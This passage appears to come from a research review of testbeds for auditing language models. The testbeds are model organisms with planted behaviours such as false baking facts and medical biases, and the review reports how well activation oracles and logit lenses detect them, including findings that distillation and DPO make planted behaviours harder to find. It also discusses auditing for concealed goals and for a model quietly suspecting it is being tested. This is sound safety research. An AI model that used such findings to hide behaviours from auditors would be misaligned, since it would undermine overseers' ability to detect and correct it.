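If the training itself leaves traces in a model, a tool's score should depend on how the developer planted the behaviour. AuditBench's results did depend on this, but possibly only because some of its models showed their behaviours more often than others. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for how often the models showed their behaviours. They planted three harmless behaviours in two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B: belief in eight false facts about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning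 submarines in military contexts.

They planted each behaviour in seven ways. Three kinds of fine-tuning, each with and without unrelated data, account for six of them:

- Transcript training uses example conversations that show the behaviour.
- Document training uses invented articles, advertisements and other texts that contain it.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

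In the seventh, the researchers put the behaviour into part of the data for OLMo's original DPO stage and reran that stage. This comes closest to how a model might pick up an unwanted behaviour during normal development.

The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions of each behaviour appeared about equally often on prompts meant to trigger it. Most versions were within 6 percentage points of the integrated one. On other prompts, the behaviours appeared in 0.14 per cent of replies on average. The resulting 61 models then served as teachers for most of 96 further models, each of which started from the other base model and learned from a teacher's replies.

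The main results come from activation oracles, which AuditBench also tested. An investigator who didn't know the behaviour had to identify it from the oracle's answers about unrelated prompts.

| Models | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Models with the behaviour integrated into the DPO stage | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
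| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Activation oracles were about two and a half times as successful on directly trained models as on students. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style that makes the behaviour easier to find. A student learns from its teacher's ordinary way of answering, so it doesn't pick up that style.

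Replacing the submarine training data with synthetic data also generally made the behaviour harder to find, by an amount that varied between training methods. Changing the base model sometimes changed which training method produced the most readable model. But shuffling the order of the baking data made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the gaps. Models matched on the rate of a behaviour can still differ in other ways, though differences in that rate can't account for most of the spread.

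The best results usually required comparing the model with the original. For Italian food, activation oracles gave very different scores across training methods with this comparison and roughly equal scores without it. An auditor of a frontier model may have no suitable original for comparison.

The experiment shows that a score on one kind of planted model is a poor estimate of the score on another. The models had about a billion parameters and harmless habits, so the experiment does not show how well activation oracles would find deception in a large model.

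### Does diluting the data help?

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated text into the fine-tuning data as the planted behaviour allows. In their tests, adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 documents about a false fact clearly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of both, no agent reached an average grade above 2 out of 5. A constant bias towards baking words no longer improves the model's predictions when many of the training texts have nothing to do with baking.

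Szablewski and colleagues found no such pattern. They used equal amounts of related and unrelated data, and used activation oracles to compare eight pairs of OLMo models. Mixing made the behaviour substantially harder to find in two pairs and easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. Results from the logit lens moderately favoured Minder and colleagues' finding, but many of the scores were too close to noise to use.

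Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the strength of the behaviour. Minder and colleagues kept the number of fact documents fixed, and mixing in unrelated data also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, especially in Llama 3.2 1B. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the behaviour equally frequent, which may have restored some of the trace. Strength can't be the whole explanation, because the other two models in Minder and colleagues' experiment lost much of their trace with a smaller loss of belief. The two studies also used different tools and different unrelated data.

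Diluting the training data can even add a new trace. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues mixed chat data into the training of models with planted medical biases. The activations of the unmixed models already showed almost no trace, so mixing had little to remove there. But the chat data contained many bulleted lists, and the share of the models' reasoning written as bulleted lists rose from 1.5 to 11.1 per cent. In all six comparisons, mixing made the reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's.

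### Measuring how realistic a model is

To check for these side effects, Wang and colleagues turn their criteria for a realistic model into five measures, each comparing the altered model with its original:

- how often the behaviour appears with its trigger, and how often without it
- general knowledge, on the multiple-choice test MMLU
- the quality of ordinary replies, on the chat test MT-Bench
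- whether a language model can tell the altered model's written reasoning from the original's, where 50 per cent accuracy is ideal
- the share of words decoded from the activation difference that relate to the planted behaviour, where zero is ideal

The researchers applied these checks to 80 of the released Pando models. Chat quality was 85.7 per cent of the original Gemma's, but the score for natural reasoning was only 46.7 per cent. When they planted the same decision rules with DPO, both scores recovered considerably. A high behaviour rate can hide such damage. Two of the baking models from *The Model Organism Lottery* showed the behaviour in 71 per cent of replies to the relevant prompts, but one of them kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation.

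Damage to the models may partly explain the logit lens's poor result in Pando. The logit lens improved most on the Pando models whose general ability had recovered most. Across 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, its success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the models' MMLU scores.

In Szablewski and colleagues' experiments, the more realistic integrated training usually made behaviours harder to find. In Wang and colleagues' analysis of some of the same models, those closer to the original in ability were easier to read with the logit lens. These findings are compatible, because realistic training and preserved ability are different properties and the two studies used different tools. But they show that scores on artificial models are not always too high, which makes it harder to correct benchmark scores for realism.

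Wang and colleagues' suite gave equally mixed results. They planted biases about gender, age and race in Llama-3.1-8B and audited the 163 versions that showed them often enough, using the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers. The lens revealed more of the race bias in versions with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in versions with better chat quality (−0.40). All of these are correlations across training recipes, so something else about a recipe may have caused both the damage and the change in readability.

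Their advice on building models has better support. For all three biases, among models that showed the bias reliably, DPO preserved more medical accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. Averaging the altered model's weights with the original's preserved even more. In one model with the age bias, the bias remained as frequent as before when the altered weights made up 80 per cent of the average, but fell below the required rate at 60 per cent or less. Medical accuracy rose from 82 to 97 per cent of the original model's as the original's share grew.

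None of the five measures directly tests whether the model is consistent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) tests this by sampling several answers to the same question and checking whether they can all be true. Frontier models scored highly, while narrowly fine-tuned models were very incoherent and sometimes confused about their own identity. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 40 per cent of its replies. It may have a stable disposition that shows only sometimes, or it may switch between incompatible characters from one reply to the next. In the second case, an auditor who reports "this model wants to cause harm" may be describing a desire the model doesn't have, even if the report matches the developer's answer key.

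Narrowly trained models still have uses. Cloud and Slocum point out that such models are worth auditing because customers can fine-tune commercial models on their own narrow data and deploy them. They add that a future model's tendency to scheme might also leave prominent traces in unrelated contexts. A tool that detects those traces would then be valuable, but nobody knows whether real scheming would leave them.

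### Behaviours that nobody planted

Researchers can avoid the effects of planting most directly by studying behaviours that arose in ordinary training. The causes of these behaviours are unknown, but they can test a proposed cause by changing the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this process in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026).

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function that returns a random number. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but it returned values up to max + min. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. When an investigating agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30, so the original names had been misleading the model.

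The agent ran many such experiments on prompts drawn mostly from real conversations. Each produced a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 percentage points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims were also plausible, because the agent had chosen to test them. The resulting test had 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

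A second agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also use an activation oracle, an SAE, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in free text. None of the three tools improved its predictions on either model. On Gemma, the area under the ROC curve changed by −0.012 to +0.004 across several limits on tool use, and every confidence interval included zero. The result was the same for agents based on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

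The tools' output sometimes corrected the agent's prediction and sometimes misled the agent, and these effects cancelled out. The output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. In the true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output contained such a connection only 0.6 per cent of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with planted behaviours to where the clue is. In a model that hides the word "gold", an auditor can look for concepts in the activations that don't appear in the prompt, and "gold" will stand out. In the random-number case, the cause was already in the prompt, so an activation tool that reports "parameter names" gives the agent no information it couldn't read there.

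This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed the question as well as the origin of the behaviour. Agents in auditing tests look for an unknown behaviour, whereas this agent had to predict the effect of a specified edit. Asking the same kind of question about planted behaviours would help separate the two explanations. The test also excluded steering and other interventions, since these can come close to running the experiment. It is therefore good evidence that three current tools add little to a strong reader of the transcript on this task, but weaker evidence about finding a behaviour that the transcript does not show.

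Another approach also tests auditing, but with secrets that researchers did not plant. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies Chinese language models that censor certain subjects. Outsiders can look up the censored facts and check whether a technique has drawn them out. The techniques include steering, further training for honesty, and forcing the first words of a reply.

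### Verdicts on frontier models

Very little public evidence exists of anyone using an interpretability tool on a frontier model and later checking its findings against independently known facts. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic's reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 used these tools for questions with no available ground truth, such as whether a model suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. The reports mostly hedge about how far to trust the answers.

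The study that introduced natural-language autoencoders is one of the few public examples of researchers using such a tool to work out why a model misbehaved. It presents four cases. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool pointed to training data in which somebody had translated the prompts but not the replies into English. In another, a model kept giving a wrong answer that contradicted its reasoning, apparently because it had memorised a wrong label.

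Karvonen and colleagues described the four behaviours to two older Claude models, whose training ended before the study appeared. For every behaviour, each model named the reported cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The tool may still have helped someone choose between plausible guesses. But the comparison assumed the study's conclusions were correct, so it can't show whether they were. Explanations that attribute a behaviour to training data are among the easiest to verify, since a developer can search that data.

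### Better testbeds or useful results

Because realistic testbeds are hard to build, some researchers prefer to judge methods by what they achieve on real models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team describes moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller tasks that stand in for the final goal.

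This approach avoids disputes about whether a network contains the mechanism in the answer key, and it has had some successes. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* notes that Zeiler and Fergus used an attribution method in 2013 to find a better image classifier, and that the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated patterns) led to better designs for another type of language model.

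However, a useful result can still rest on a wrong explanation. Makelov and colleagues showed that edits can change the facts a model states without showing where it stores them. Proxy tasks, like other benchmarks, may also become worse measures of the real goal the more researchers optimise for them. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which broadly supports Google DeepMind's shift, warns of this problem, known as Goodhart's law.

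The choice between testbeds and tests of usefulness depends mainly on whether anyone can observe the outcome. If a developer wants to remove an error from a program-writing model, the error rate shows whether a method helped, and a known circuit adds little. If the question is whether a model is concealing a goal, the model may behave the same either way until it is too late to matter. Karvonen and colleagues argue that tools are most needed in such cases, and that researchers should practise on questions of the same form with known answers. Testbeds are hard to replace for this, because researchers can catch a confident wrong answer only if they know the right one. The null result on natural behaviours also shows that tests of usefulness are no easier to pass, since all three tools failed to beat a capable agent that simply read the conversation.

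### Rules for designing a test

The evidence supports several rules for people who build or use these testbeds:

- Plant each behaviour in several ways and in more than one base model, and report the spread of scores. Students of DPO-trained teachers are a cheap source of hard cases.
- Match the versions on how often they show the behaviour, and measure that rate without the trigger too.
- Compare every altered model with its original on general ability, consistency, writing style and activations. If it has drifted too far, try DPO or average the weights before adding unrelated data, and measure again after any change.
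- Report results with and without access to the original model.
- Give the baseline agent the same transcripts and a comparable number of queries, so that a tool gets credit only for what it adds.
- Before blaming a method for a failure, vary the feature of the testbed that might have caused it. For gradient methods on InterpBench, that means networks trained to different levels of certainty.
- Include some behaviours that nobody planted, and establish their causes by experiment before running the tool.
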